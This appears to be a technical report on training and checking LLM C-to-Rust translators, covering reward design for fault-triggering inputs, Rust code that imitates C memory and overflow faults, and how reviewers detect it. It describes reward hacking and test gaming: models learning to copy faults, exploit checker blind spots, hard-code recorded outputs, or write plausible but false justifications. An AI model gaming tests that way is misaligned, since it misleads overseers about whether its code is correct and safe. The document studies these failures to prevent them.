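A designer may want to reward an error more than a panic, because Tadesse and colleagues warn that panics stop the program immediately. Under GRPO, though, the size of the bonus has little effect when the translations are otherwise equal. One error scored 1.0 among seven panics scored 0.99 again gets an advantage of +2.65.

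The right value is the hardest of the three to check, because the C program cannot supply it. For `mid`, the scorer could calculate the average with larger integers and confirm that the result, 2,000,000,000, fits the return type. For a hash function, the exact result may be far too large for the type, and the bad read has no right value.

Withholding credit for matching the C program's output can also penalise a good repair. For example, removing the video encoder's unused read leaves the output unchanged. The scorer can test whether the output depends on a bad read by changing the memory that the program should not have read. If `limit` changes from 10 to 20, the C version of `mid` returns 13 instead of 8, so the 8 depended on the bad read. Changing the extra element in the encoder would not change the output, so a translation that matches it should get full credit.

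### Wrong labels

Both alternatives fall back on strict output matching when a fault-triggering input is labelled "defined", so a single missed fault can restore the pressure to imitate. Suppose the labelling tools detect the overflow in `mid` but miss the bad read. A reward that leaves out inputs with detected faults then uses four inputs. The three translations with safe indexing each score 0.75 and the imitation scores 1.0, which gives the imitation an advantage of +1.73.

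Suppose the reward credits panics, errors and right values but not wrapped sums. With the same missed label, plain safe code, the 64-bit version and the imitation all earn 0.8, while the wrapping version with safe indexing earns 0.6. The imitation loses credit for its wrapped sum but gains it back on the bad read.

Even careful labelling misses some faults. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations* screened its inputs much as described above, with two sanitizers, two compilers and three optimisation levels, but still had to exclude two cases by hand. In one, the C program read leftover data from the stack, and the sanitizers missed it. A related problem gave Kim and colleagues 23 false alarms with R2C2, which compares compiled code.

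The opposite mistake is to label a defined input as fault-triggering, for example because a sanitizer reported an overflow that the project's compiler flags make defined. Leaving that input out only loses a test, but giving credit for a panic on it may reward a bug in the translation. Such bugs are common enough to matter. The re-test found 30 crashes on inputs where the C is well defined, and nine of ACTOR's accepted translations crashed on text that was not valid UTF-8 or on missing input. When it is uncertain whether an input is defined, leaving it out is therefore safer than scoring it under either rule.

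The damage from wrong labels depends on whether they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python and corrupted its test results. In one set of runs, they chose groups of answers at random and reversed every test result in them. With 20% of groups reversed, the final scores were within one percentage point of those from clean training, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. Noise that affected answers in the same group differently appeared to do more harm. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.854 when test results were reversed separately, compared with 0.900 without noise. Some of these settings had only two runs.

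However, Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that this does not model a checker's persistent blind spots. A missed fault in `mid` is a persistent blind spot, so the same imitation earns a reward every time the function appears, and the model can learn to produce it.

Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers that a model can learn to produce may stop its progress or ruin its performance. In one controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit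 it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) treats systematic errors, such as accepting any answer with a certain word, as a special case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

Models also learn to avoid answers that a checker wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected English answers. Strict output matching can wrongly reject plain safe code, so models may learn to avoid writing it.

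These results don't show how quickly a translation model would learn to copy faults. The model can be rewarded only for imitations it happens to write. If one translation in a hundred reads `limit`, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain one. Wrapping arithmetic is far more common in Rust, so a model would probably learn to wrap every sum before it learned to imitate bad reads. TRAVEL's search could speed up this learning by exploring many translations and passing on those that match.

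Some faulty tests seem to do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests accepted wrong Python programs. Training reward rose about 8 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the model did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 training steps. Faults in C could also do little harm if they are rare and differ from one function to the next.

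No published experiment appears to have compared the code written by C-to-Rust models trained with and without fault-triggering inputs. The safety figures for TRAVEL are not a substitute for that comparison. On 100 functions from Huawei, reinforcement learning raised the share of translations with unsafe code from 10% to 19% for one Qwen model and lowered it from 11% to 5% for a smaller one. These figures also would not show faults reproduced in safe code, as in `mid`.

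### Outcomes by input label

The table combines the scoring rules that work best in the `mid` example. To earn credit in the two fault columns, a translation must match the C program on every defined input. In the overflow column, the wrapped value earns credit only if several builds agree on it and the program does not use it as a size or an index.

| What the Rust does | Defined | Fault-triggering: overflow | Fault-triggering: access outside an array | Uncertain |
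|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reference binary's output | credit | credit | no credit, unless the output does not depend on the bad access | not scored |
| Panics at the fault | no credit, unless the C also stops there | credit | credit | not scored |
| Reports an error the caller can handle | no credit, unless the C reports the same error | credit | credit | not scored |
| Gives the mathematically right value where the C does not | no credit | credit | usually no such value | not scored |
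| Silently gives any other output | no credit | no credit | no credit | not scored |

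## Recognising Rust written to reproduce a C fault

If the labelling tools miss the bad read in `mid`, a reviewer can recognise an imitation of it only from the Rust source code. To do that, the reviewer has to know what an ordinary translation of the same C looks like.

### What C2Rust emits

C2Rust is a useful baseline because it follows fixed rules and has no access to the expected outputs. Immunant's *c2rust 0.22.1* describes the result as unsafe Rust that closely mirrors the C. The tool is designed mainly to preserve what the program does.

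C2Rust's output for arithmetic depends on the C type. Galois, which develops C2Rust with Immunant, explains that the translator gets types from the Clang compiler because they determine how each operator behaves and whether it can overflow. Unsigned addition becomes a call to a wrapping method, so a `size_t` loop counter advances with `i = i.wrapping_add(1)`. Signed addition keeps the ordinary operator, so an `int` counter advances with `i += 1`. A reader commenting on LWN's *Project for porting C to Rust gains Mozilla's backing (InfoWorld)* (2016) found the same distinction in the source of Corrode, an earlier translator.

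C2Rust translates indexing differently depending on whether the C code indexes a declared array or a pointer. *Translating bzip2 with c2rust* (de Vries, 2025) shows both cases. `array[i]` on a local array becomes `array[i as usize]`, which Rust bounds-checks, but `p[i]` on a pointer becomes `*p.offset(i as isize)`, which Rust doesn't check. C allows a negative index on a pointer, which C2Rust can't rule out, and the pointer has no length to check the index against.

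`mid` adds signed integers from a declared array, so by these rules its translation is roughly:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn mid(mut r: rec, mut i: libc::c_int) -> libc::c_int {
    return (r.a[i as usize] + r.a[(i + 1 as libc::c_int) as usize])
        / 2 as libc::c_int;
}
```

Like the plain safe translation, this version panics on the bad read. "Bug-for-bug compatible", de Vries's description of C2Rust's output, is too strong for code like this but fits better where the C uses pointers. If `mid` took an `int *a`, C2Rust's version would read past the array just as the C does, even though nobody had tried to reproduce the fault.

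### Five ways to reproduce the faults in `mid`

The simplest imitation uses wrapping arithmetic where the C code has signed arithmetic:

```rust
r.a[i].wrapping_add(r.a[i + 1]) / 2
```

A Rust average function that adds with `wrapping_add` returns a negative result in every build when the sum of two positive numbers overflows. Memory stays safe as long as nothing uses the result as a size or an index, but the caller gets a wrong number. Turning on overflow checks no longer exposes the fault, and neither does counting unsafe operations, because the code has none. Reviewers can expect to see this form often, because signed overflow caused 20 of the 23 false alarms that Kim and colleagues had when they compared compiled programs. The fault is harder to spot when the code adds in 64 bits and converts the sum back with `as i32`, which drops the same bits and never panics but doesn't contain the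 word "wrapping".

The bad read takes more effort. One way is to move a raw pointer past the array:

```rust
let p = r.a.as_ptr();
unsafe { (*p.add(i)).wrapping_add(*p.add(i + 1)) / 2 }
```

This returns 8 only if `limit` follows the array in memory. Rust guarantees that order only if the struct has the `#[repr(C)]` attribute, which C2Rust adds to every struct anyway. The code is as dangerous as the original, because with a larger `i` it reads beyond the struct, and if `i` comes from a file, whoever wrote the file chooses which address is read.

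Unchecked indexing is similar but looks tidier:

```rust
unsafe { r.a.get_unchecked(i).wrapping_add(*r.a.get_unchecked(i + 1)) / 2 }
```

`get_unchecked` skips the bounds check and leaves the caller to ensure that the index is within the array. An out-of-bounds index is undefined behaviour in Rust, so the compiler may assume that `i` is 0 and return 5, as a C compiler may. In debug builds, recent versions of Rust's standard library still check the index and stop the program if it is out of bounds, so this Rust code may match the C only in release builds.

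Counting unsafe code will detect both of these if it counts operations rather than functions. Tadesse and colleagues describe a function in which C2SaferRust removed the word `unsafe` from the signature but kept an operation on a raw pointer inside. This lowers the number of unsafe functions by one, but callers can now pass a bad pointer without any warning. Okhravi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the compiler report each operation that needs an unsafe context, though they still can't tell automatically whether the program needed that operation. One team in their evaluation wrote a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

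The next form needs no unsafe code. The translator merges the array and its neighbour into one longer array:

```rust
struct Rec { v: [i32; 3] }   // a[0], a[1], limit

fn mid(r: Rec, i: usize) -> i32 {
    r.v[i].wrapping_add(r.v[i + 1]) / 2
}
```

With i = 1 this averages 6 and 10 and returns 8. Rust now checks the index against three elements instead of two, so the damage cannot spread beyond the struct, but everything that was possible inside the struct in C is still possible. If Wallach's password program were translated into entirely safe Rust with the buffer and the success flag merged in the same way, it would still let someone in with the wrong password.

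Finally, the translator can add a branch for the faulty input:

```rust
if i == 1 && r.a == [4, 6] { return 8; }
```

This reproduces only the recorded output. For any other array with `i` = 1, the function continues to the next line. The earlier version of `mid`, which reads `r.limit` when `i` is 1, has a more general branch that agrees with the C code for every value of `limit`. Neither branch can corrupt memory or add to a count of unsafe code, but both give the caller a meaningless number that looks like an average.

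Counts of unsafe code are therefore least useful for the kind of Rust that models are likely to write. When told to write safe Rust, the six models tested in *SafeTrans* (2025) used unsafe blocks in 0.89% to 4.4% of their translations. Clippy, Rust's standard tool for finding questionable code, is not much help either. Tadesse and colleagues found that it checks for misuse of Rust's own types and often misses C-style hazards, such as an unchecked raw pointer in a global variable.

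### When the raw pointer is undefined in Rust too

Whether Rust allows the raw-pointer version of `mid` to read `limit` depends on where the pointer came from. According to Rust's pointer module documentation, a pointer consists of an address and a provenance, which is its permission to access certain memory. Pointers derived from another pointer inherit its permission. Some operations, such as borrowing one field of a struct, can shrink the permission, but none can enlarge it. Reading memory outside the permission is undefined behaviour, even if the address is valid and holds an ordinary integer.

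The struct occupies 12 bytes, and the array takes up the first eight. Here are two pointers to the same address:

```rust
let p = r.a.as_ptr();                   // from the array
let q = (&r as *const Rec).cast::<i32>();   // from the whole struct
```

Moving either pointer forward by two integers is allowed, because the new address is still inside the struct. Reading through `q` is also allowed, because `q` comes from a reference to all 12 bytes. But `p` comes from a reference to the array, and Rust guarantees such a reference access only to the array's eight bytes. Rust's documentation says it is "not yet determined" whether and when access is limited to exactly those bytes. Reading `limit` through `p` may therefore be undefined behaviour, and its status could change as Rust's rules develop.

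If the neighbour is a separate variable, the rules are already clear. A design document for Rust gives an example with two one-byte variables that both hold 42. The program takes a pointer to the first variable, moves it forward by a byte, and checks whether it now has the address of the second. If it does, the program writes 10 through the pointer and prints the second variable. The compiler may assume the second variable still holds 42 and print that, because the pointer has no permission to change that variable even when the addresses match.

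A translation that relies on such a pointer can match the C program throughout training, then stop matching after a compiler update or a change of optimisation level. Training would have rewarded an output that the Rust source does not guarantee.

Deriving the pointer from the whole struct removes this uncertainty but hardly helps a reviewer, because the Rust then reproduces the fault reliably for i = 1 and no tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust will report it.

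### Legitimate uses of the same code

Each of these forms, apart from the recorded answer, also has honest uses. Wrapping arithmetic has the most. The documentation in Rustmax's *Struct Wrapping* explains that ordinary `+` is for sums that should never overflow, while some code, such as hashing, relies on the overflow. A typical hash in C multiplies an unsigned 32-bit number by 31 and adds the next character:

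```c
h = h * 31 + c;
```

The product wraps after a few characters, so the correct Rust is `h.wrapping_mul(31).wrapping_add(c)`, with `c` converted to the same type as `h`. Plain `*` and `+` would panic in a debug build on almost any long string. Checksums and many random number generators also rely on wrapping. The wrapping methods are also correct for signed arithmetic in a project that compiles its C with `-fwrapv`.

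An explicit method also shows what the programmer meant. Mozilla has C++ functions for this purpose, which a comment in the source compares to Rust's `wrapping_add`. They make the dependence on wraparound explicit and avoid signed overflow, which is undefined in C++. But a model translating code to match outputs may have used `wrapping_add` only because the plain operator failed a test.

Unsigned integer wrapping can be dangerous even though C defines it. The secure-coding rules of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) forbid it in array indices, pointer arithmetic and the sizes of memory allocations. Suppose a program allocates four bytes for each of 1,073,741,825 elements and calculates the total in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic. The total wraps to 4, so the program allocates room for only one element. A Rust translation that uses `wrapping_mul` reproduces this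 mistake. It then panics at the second element if it uses safe indexing, or writes past the end of the allocation, as the C does, if it uses raw pointers.

Merged arrays can also appear in Rust that doesn't reproduce a fault. C allows arrays whose dimensions the program computes at run time, and C2Rust stores a nested one as a single flat `Vec`, Rust's growable array, and calculates each element's position. Galois explains that C requires this layout. Those elements all belong to one array in the C program, whereas the merged version of `mid` combines an array with an unrelated limit.

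One argument for unchecked indexing is speed. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026), which examines why translated Rust can run slower than the C, found bounds checks left in the optimised program even where the index's possible range proves them unnecessary. Removing such a check is reasonable if the proof is right. For `mid`, the proof would have to show that `i` is always 0. The test with `i = 1` is a counterexample unless no real caller can pass 1.

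### The reviewer's tests, in order

The translation should be run under Miri, an interpreter that executes Rust and reports undefined behaviour, including out-of-bounds accesses, uses after free and uninitialised reads (Rust's *Miri*). Miri detects only what happens during the run, so the inputs should include those that trigger the fault and any whose status is uncertain. *Yuga* (2023) reports a test on 27 memory bugs planted in Rust code, in which Miri found all 27 when it was also given code that triggered the bug, and none otherwise.

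For `mid`, Miri reports the unchecked index. Whether it accepts the read through the raw pointer derived from the array depends on which of its two models of pointer rules is used, Stacked Borrows or Tree Borrows. Stacked Borrows confines a reference to the object it refers to and rejects the read of `limit`, while Tree Borrows allows the pointer to reach the rest of the struct. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) likewise found Tree Borrows significantly more permissive on real libraries. Running both models takes little extra work, and a disagreement between them is a reason to look at the code. The reviewer should also try i = 2, because the pointer derived from the whole struct passes under both models with i = 1 but reads outside the struct with i = 2.

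Miri can't run every program. Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026) report in *Miri* that the tool executed more than 70% of the tests in over 100,000 Rust libraries. Calls into C code are a common obstacle, and C2Rust's output calls the C library constantly. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) gathered 10,478 test cases that Miri could not handle, and its own tool found eight previously unknown bugs among them. Testing a translated program one function at a time, without the parts that read files or print, often helps. A program that passes Miri today should compile correctly with today's compiler, but later rules may make its behaviour undefined, as *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025) warns.

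Rebuilding the translation with overflow checks shows whether its source wraps explicitly. Rust's *Operator expressions* describes the compiler option `-C overflow-checks`, which turns the checks on in any build. If the program now panics instead of producing a negative average, the source contains a plain `+` and matched the C program only because release builds wrap, so it is an ordinary translation rather than an imitation of the fault. If the program still produces the negative average, the source wraps explicitly, through a method or a conversion, and the reviewer has to find out why. *SafeTrans* notes that the checks can slow down programs that do a lot of arithmetic, but this doesn't matter in a test build.

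**Changing the neighbouring field** also tests the Rust. With a = {4, 6} and i = 1, raising `limit` from 10 to 20 changes the C program's answer from 8 to 13. A correct average of the array's elements can't depend on `limit`, so if the Rust answer changes with it, that answer comes from the bad read. This test catches the merged array, which Miri accepts. It also catches a recorded answer, because that stays at 8 when the C program's answer changes.

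| Rust version of `mid` | Unsafe operations | Miri, i = 1 | Output as `limit` goes from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe indexing | none | panic, no undefined behaviour | panic both times |
| Raw pointer from the array | yes | depends on the model | usually 8, then 13 |
| Raw pointer from the whole struct | yes | no report | 8, then 13 |
| Unchecked indexing | yes | report | often 8, then 13 |
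| Merged array | none | no report | 8, then 13 |
| Branch that reads `r.limit` | none | no report | 8, then 13 |
| Branch that returns 8 | none | no report | 8 both times |

The field next to the array is the right one to change only if the bad index lands there. If an index can reach further, the reviewer should vary the other fields one at a time.

A reviewer can quickly compare wrapping calls with the C types by running C2Rust on the same C file. If the model's translation wraps where C2Rust's does not, the C arithmetic is probably signed, and the wrapping call needs an explanation. The reviewer should also look for narrowing conversions, which can have the same effect.

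The declared type alone can mislead a reviewer, because C widens small integers before it calculates. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* includes a function from FLOURINE's released files that packs four bytes into one 32-bit number. The C shifts the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. The Rust applies `wrapping_shl` to each byte before widening it. On an 8-bit type, that method takes the shift distance modulo 8, so all three distances become zero and the function just adds the original bytes together. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992. These wrapping calls are a translation error rather than a reproduction of a C fault, and a reviewer who accepted them because the bytes are unsigned would miss it.

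Rust programmers already expect a comment justifying each unsafe block. Reviewers could also ask for a written reason for wrapping calls on signed values and for arrays that combine several C variables. A useful comment identifies the C line and what depends on its result, such as files in which the program stores the hash. A comment like "`limit` follows `a` in memory" describes how the Rust imitates the C but gives no reason to keep the imitation.

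The reviewer then has to check the reason, because a model can write a convincing one for almost anything. Okhravi and colleagues print a comment that they consider acceptable justification for silencing a Clippy warning, but its reason does not hold. The translation writes out the digits of π for a 32-bit constant, and the comment says that Rust's built-in 32-bit constant is unsuitable because the C calculates angles in 64 bits. Both constants round to the same 32-bit number, so using the built-in one would change nothing. Checking is easier for `mid`. If the comment says that callers rely on the 8, the reviewer can ask which callers, and run them with a different `limit`.

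## How often equality checks reject safe translations

`mid` is an invented function, so it can't show how often an equality check rejects safe translations of ordinary C. The best figures come from R2C2, the tool Kim and colleagues built to prove refinement, because it can distinguish wrong translations from those that differ from the C only after a fault.

They prompted OpenAI's gpt-6-sol model to translate 519 short C programs into safe, idiomatic Rust. The programs average 13.3 lines, and the longest has 154. Of these, 504 come from a collection of algorithm exercises on numbers, strings and arrays, and the other 15 are pieces of real projects that use structs and pointers.

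R2C2 compiles both versions to LLVM IR, and a second model, gpt-6.1-sol, tries to write a proof of refinement. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof, so a mistake by the model can't cause a false pass. If the model decides no proof exists, it proposes an input on which the two programs differ. R2C2 then runs both programs on that input and discards the counterexample if the compiled C has undefined behaviour there.

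The researchers chose each program's allowed inputs by hand from a short list of restrictions, such as a positive integer, a non-empty list or a string of decimal digits. R2C2 also passes every array with its true length.

R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct for every allowed input. It found counterexamples for 26 and failed on 7, four of them because it doesn't support recursive structs. Kim and colleagues checked the 26 counterexamples by hand and found that only 3 were genuine.

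### The 26 counterexamples

The 23 false cases come from comparing compiled code, where C operations with undefined behavior may already have a definite result. Twenty involve signed overflow, and the other three involve an access past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array.

One of the overflow cases is a C function that declares a table whose size depends on its arguments:

```c
bool subset[n + 1][sum + 1];
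```

The Rust translation builds the same table with `vec![vec![false; (sum + 1) as usize]; (n + 1) as usize]`. If `sum` is `INT_MAX`, the largest `int` in C, `sum + 1` overflows, but the compiled programs still behave in a specific way.

| Step | Compiled C | Compiled Rust |
|---|---|---|
| `sum + 1` in 32 bits | -2,147,483,648 | -2,147,483,648 |
| The same value widened to 64 bits | 2,147,483,648 | 18,446,744,071,562,067,968 |
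| Result | allocates rows of that length | panics, because the size is impossible |

The sums agree, but the C version fills the new upper bits with zeros, while the Rust version fills them with copies of the sign bit. The C program allocates a table and the Rust program panics, so R2C2 reports a difference, even though panicking is a good response to the overflow.

The verdict depends on whether the compiled code marks the addition as one that never overflows. If LLVM IR has this mark, an overflow still counts as undefined. Clang kept the mark on `n + 1` but not on `sum + 1` in the same declaration. If `n + 1` overflowed instead, R2C2 would accept any Rust translation.

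An ordinary test would probably not have produced this disagreement. Each row of the table would take 2 GB, and Linux normally gives a program 8 MB of stack, so the C program would crash. Running the C source on the proposed input with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would also have exposed the overflow, which suggests most of the 23 could be resolved without human review.

Probably more than these 23 programs have reachable faults, because some faults don't make the proof fail. The proof succeeds if the undefined behaviour survives into the compiled C, or if both programs wrap on overflow and continue in the same way. The second case is common here because the researchers compiled the Rust with optimisation and without overflow checks. The mix of faults also partly reflects the set-up. None of the available restrictions puts an upper limit on an integer, so overflow stays possible, while passing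 true array lengths rules out a common cause of bad reads.

The three genuine counterexamples are mild. In one, the C code stores the length of a string in an `int`, which keeps only the lower 32 bits. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the C code copies three characters into an array of four. The Rust translation also cuts the length to 3, but then loops over the whole string and panics at the fourth character. The C code's behavior is well defined on ordinary compilers, so this is a translation error, though only a string of more than 4 GB triggers it.

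The other two have the same cause. The C code allocates memory with `calloc`, which returns a null pointer when memory runs out, while the Rust code uses `vec!`, which panics. Kim and colleagues note that some would call this translation correct, since `vec!` is the usual way to allocate in Rust and allocation rarely fails. They could change R2C2 to model allocation as never failing.

Because gpt-6-sol made almost no mistakes on these programs, most of R2C2's counterexamples were false. R2C2 gave false counterexamples for 23 of the 509 translations with no known mistake and no failed proof attempt, or 4.5%, but these made up 88% of all its counterexamples. With weaker translators, false counterexamples are the minority. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* began with 180 candidate defects in the output of eleven systems and dropped 12 of them, or 7%, for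 undefined behaviour or broken preconditions. Its test inputs were also less extreme, which lowers that percentage.

As models improve, then, a larger share of the translations that an equality check rejects will be good ones. This could matter more in training than the 4.5% suggests, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. Once a model handles the defined inputs reliably, those differences will increasingly come from functions with faults.

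R2C2 is too slow to serve as the reward. It took an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, so scoring a group of eight would cost about $23. The slowest program, which had a triple-nested loop, took over five and a half hours. In a separate trial, the proofs for the two public functions of a 312-line image library took 12.6 and 7.0 hours. A designer could afford to use R2C2 to audit a sample of the translations that a cheaper reward rejects.

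### Two older checkers on the same translations

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) presents a translator with a stricter check. VERT compiles the C to WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run, and mechanically converts the result into Rust. This Rust is hard to maintain, but it behaves like the compiled C, so VERT uses it as the reference for the language model's version. It compares the two on random inputs and then with Kani, a model checker that covers all inputs up to a limit on loop iterations.

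VERT requires that, for all inputs, neither program crashes and both produce identical outputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement can flag some equivalent programs as faulty. They let the user add assumptions about unsigned integers and non-ASCII text, but these don't cover undefined behaviour.

Kim and colleagues ran VERT on their 519 translations, along with RustAssure, the symbolic-execution tool by Bai and Palit.

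| Checker | Translations | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | all 519 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | all 519 | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| VERT | the 486 that R2C2 proved | 152 | 120 | 214 |
| RustAssure | all 519 | 147 | 74 | 298 |
| RustAssure | the 486 that R2C2 proved | 142 | 68 | 276 |

None of VERT's 120 counterexamples to proved translations was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had called the function with invalid inputs, such as an array with an unrelated number as its length. In 23, it had altered the program before checking it, for example by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones. In the remaining 32, it had required equality instead of refinement. The paper's example is a C program with undefined behaviour whose Rust translation panics.

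In VERT, a false counterexample affects later translation attempts as well as the reported results. VERT adds the failing inputs to the next prompt, with an instruction to make the outputs on them match the source program's, and can repeat this up to 20 times. If a failing input triggers a fault in the source program, the model is instructed to reproduce that fault, much as a reward based on strict output matching would encourage it to do.

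The original experiments don't clearly show whether models complied. When Anthropic's Claude 2 translated 520 C programs, feeding back counterexamples raised the number of translations that passed random testing from 195 to 209. The number that also passed the bounded Kani check rose from 29 to 193. But the re-test found that none of the 90 bounded passes in VERT's published records reached the comparison between the two programs, so the second increase means little.

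VERT's published checks also accepted 48 plainly wrong translations. One should compute n(2n − 1) but computes n², so it gives 9 instead of 15 when n is 3. When the re-test properly fuzzed the 36 wrong translations of simple numeric functions, for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported failures in 24. Only 6 of those failures were real differences on inputs where the C is well defined. The other 18 translations were also wrong, but the reported inputs would not have helped anyone find the mistake.

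RustAssure's 68 differences are harder to use as evidence, because the tool compares symbolic expressions for the two return values and gives no input to inspect. Kim and colleagues traced some differences to mismatched arguments and others to analyses that ran out of time and left incomplete expressions. They don't report how many, if any, came from undefined behaviour. They found the translation to be wrong in only one of the tool's 74 reports.

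Bai and Palit got far better results in their own evaluation, with an average precision of 85.7% on one library and 88.2% on another, so about six in seven of the tool's reports were right. Part of the gap arises because they translated with models from 2024 and earlier, which made many more mistakes for the tool to find.

### What 32 of 519 estimates

The 32 cases are the closest thing to a direct count of acceptable translations that an equality check rejected because of undefined behaviour. Their share depends on which total they are compared with.

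| Count | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 519 | 6.2% | All translations, including those on which VERT gave no result |
| 32 of 272 | 11.8% | Proved translations on which VERT reached a verdict |
| 97 of 272 | 35.7% | The same, with the 65 invalid inputs added |

The middle figure is the fairest estimate for VERT, since a checker that times out hasn't accepted or rejected anything. It may still be low, because VERT also gave counterexamples for 11 of the 23 translations on which R2C2 raised a false alarm, and Kim and colleagues don't classify those 11.

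For a training reward, the last row may be more accurate. A person can see that a test is wrong if it gives a length of 10 for a three-element array. An automatic reward penalises the safe Rust for panicking where the C returned a number, whether or not the test is at fault. R2C2 could exclude bad lengths because it pairs arrays with their lengths and because the researchers had set restrictions for each of the 519 programs. Nobody will set restrictions for each program in a large training set.

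The choice of test inputs could raise or lower the rate. If two 32-bit integers are drawn uniformly from the whole range, their sum overflows one time in four, so random testing often triggers overflow. A language model that writes five sensible inputs per function, as in TRAVEL, will trigger it much less often. Even VERT and RustAssure each accepted 5 of the 23 translations behind R2C2's false alarms, because neither tested values as extreme as `INT_MAX`.

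The choice of programs biases the rate in the opposite direction. Exercises of a dozen lines rarely manage memory by hand, unlike old C libraries, which do so constantly, so out-of-bounds reads and uses after free are probably underrepresented. A rate of 6% or 12% on these programs is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a network server.

The rejection rate also depends on the translator's goal, which here was to write safe, idiomatic Rust. A model already trained to match outputs might use `wrapping_add` throughout and fail far fewer comparisons. A proof of refinement also doesn't show that all 32 translations responded well to the fault.

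Changing the rule would remove these rejections without a proof assistant. The conditional equality used by Dasu and colleagues would accept all 32 if its safety condition excluded undefined behaviour. The fidelity rule of Okhravi and colleagues would still reject them on unflagged tests where the C output is stable.

### Translations written by people

*Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides earlier evidence from larger programs. Undergraduates in a computer security course each had 20 days to translate one of eight C programs of 322 to 536 lines: six command-line utilities, a text compression library (shoco) and a library that parses web addresses (urlparser). The students could use any tools, including language models, but the result had to be entirely safe Rust and behave like the original. They wrote their own tests, aiming to cover at least 85% of the C code's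 lines.

Thirty-three of the students agreed to let the researchers use their work, which yielded 31 finished translations. The researchers ran a fuzzer on each C program for an hour and took up to 300 of the resulting inputs. They ignored trivial differences such as the format of error messages.

None of the 31 translations matched the C code on every input. On average, they differed from it on 68% of the tests (range 37% to 100%). Li and colleagues sort the differences into three groups, which should be judged differently.

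| Difference | Typical cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output encoding | Rust's text functions reject bytes that aren't valid UTF-8 | Usually a mistake, but harmless if users only have valid text |
| Safety abort | Rust stops at a bad index or a missing value where the C carries on or crashes | Expected, because the C is undefined |
| Logical difference | Both programs finish normally with different results | Usually a plain mistake |

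Encoding differences were common throughout, and every translation had logical differences. Safety aborts were concentrated in shoco and urlparser, the two programs with known memory errors. The 68% therefore does not measure undefined behaviour. It also does not measure how often a user would notice a difference, because fuzzers favour strange inputs that reach new parts of a program.

The plain mistakes were often small. When the C version of `fmt`, a text formatter, centres a seven-character word in a ten-column line, it puts two of the three spare spaces before the word, but one student's Rust translation puts only one there. The same translation measures characters by their size in bytes instead of their width on the screen. The student's tests ran the faulty lines and passed, but they used only plain English letters and even numbers of spare spaces. All the students who translated `fmt`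 also left out a feature that replaces each invalid byte with a question mark. The C is well defined in these cases, so an equality check is right to reject the Rust.

A comparison with professional code supports this reading. Li and colleagues fuzzed the `test` command from uutils, an established Rust version of the GNU utilities, against GNU's C version. The two differed on 50.6% of 300 inputs, with no safety aborts. At least 23.6% were substantial differences, mostly in the meaning of the error messages.

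The C programs contained three known vulnerabilities, and every translation of the affected programs removed them. In shoco, a malformed byte makes the C code read past the end of a three-element array, while the Rust code stops at the bounds check. In urlparser, an address without `://` makes the C code skip past the end of the string and print whatever follows it in memory. All five Rust versions of urlparser caught this error at run time.

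The third vulnerability is a use after free. urlparser keeps a pointer to the caller's text, so if the caller frees the text and then requests a summary of the address, the C code reads freed memory. Rust's borrowing rules forbid this, so all five students copied the text. Their versions print the correct address, while the C code may print anything. Strict output matching would count the correct address as an error whenever the freed memory had changed.

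Safety did not always require a panic. Two of the five urlparser translations had no safety aborts in the fuzz tests because they avoided `unwrap`. Seven of the eight programs had at least one translation like this.

Li and colleagues also tested Laertes and Crown, two automatic tools meant to make C2Rust's output safer. On urlparser, the output of both tools passed every test in the comparison, so it would have received the maximum score from a reward based on those tests. But the code was almost entirely unsafe and still contained both of the C program's memory errors.

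## Testing whether the memory errors are gone

More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the memory errors that Laertes and Crown left in urlparser, because matching output is not evidence that an error is gone.

| Test input | Outputs agree | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reach the fault | No evidence about the fault | A translation error |
| Reaches the fault | The Rust reproduces the fault, or the fault never affects the output | The Rust removes the fault, or makes a new mistake |

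A tester needs inputs that reach the fault and must check what the Rust code does with them, not only whether it matches the C code.

### Replaying known exploits

Old C programs often have publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each with a CVE number and many with an exploit, an input that triggers the fault. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* uses such exploits to test a translation of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter of about 17,000 lines. The current mujs no longer has these faults, so the researchers put back 20 of its 30 recorded vulnerabilities. The other ten no longer applied or conflicted with later ones. Reboot, their system of cooperating coding agents, then translated the faulty program into Rust without any `unsafe` blocks. The researchers ran the exploits on both the C and Rust versions and read the code behind each vulnerability.

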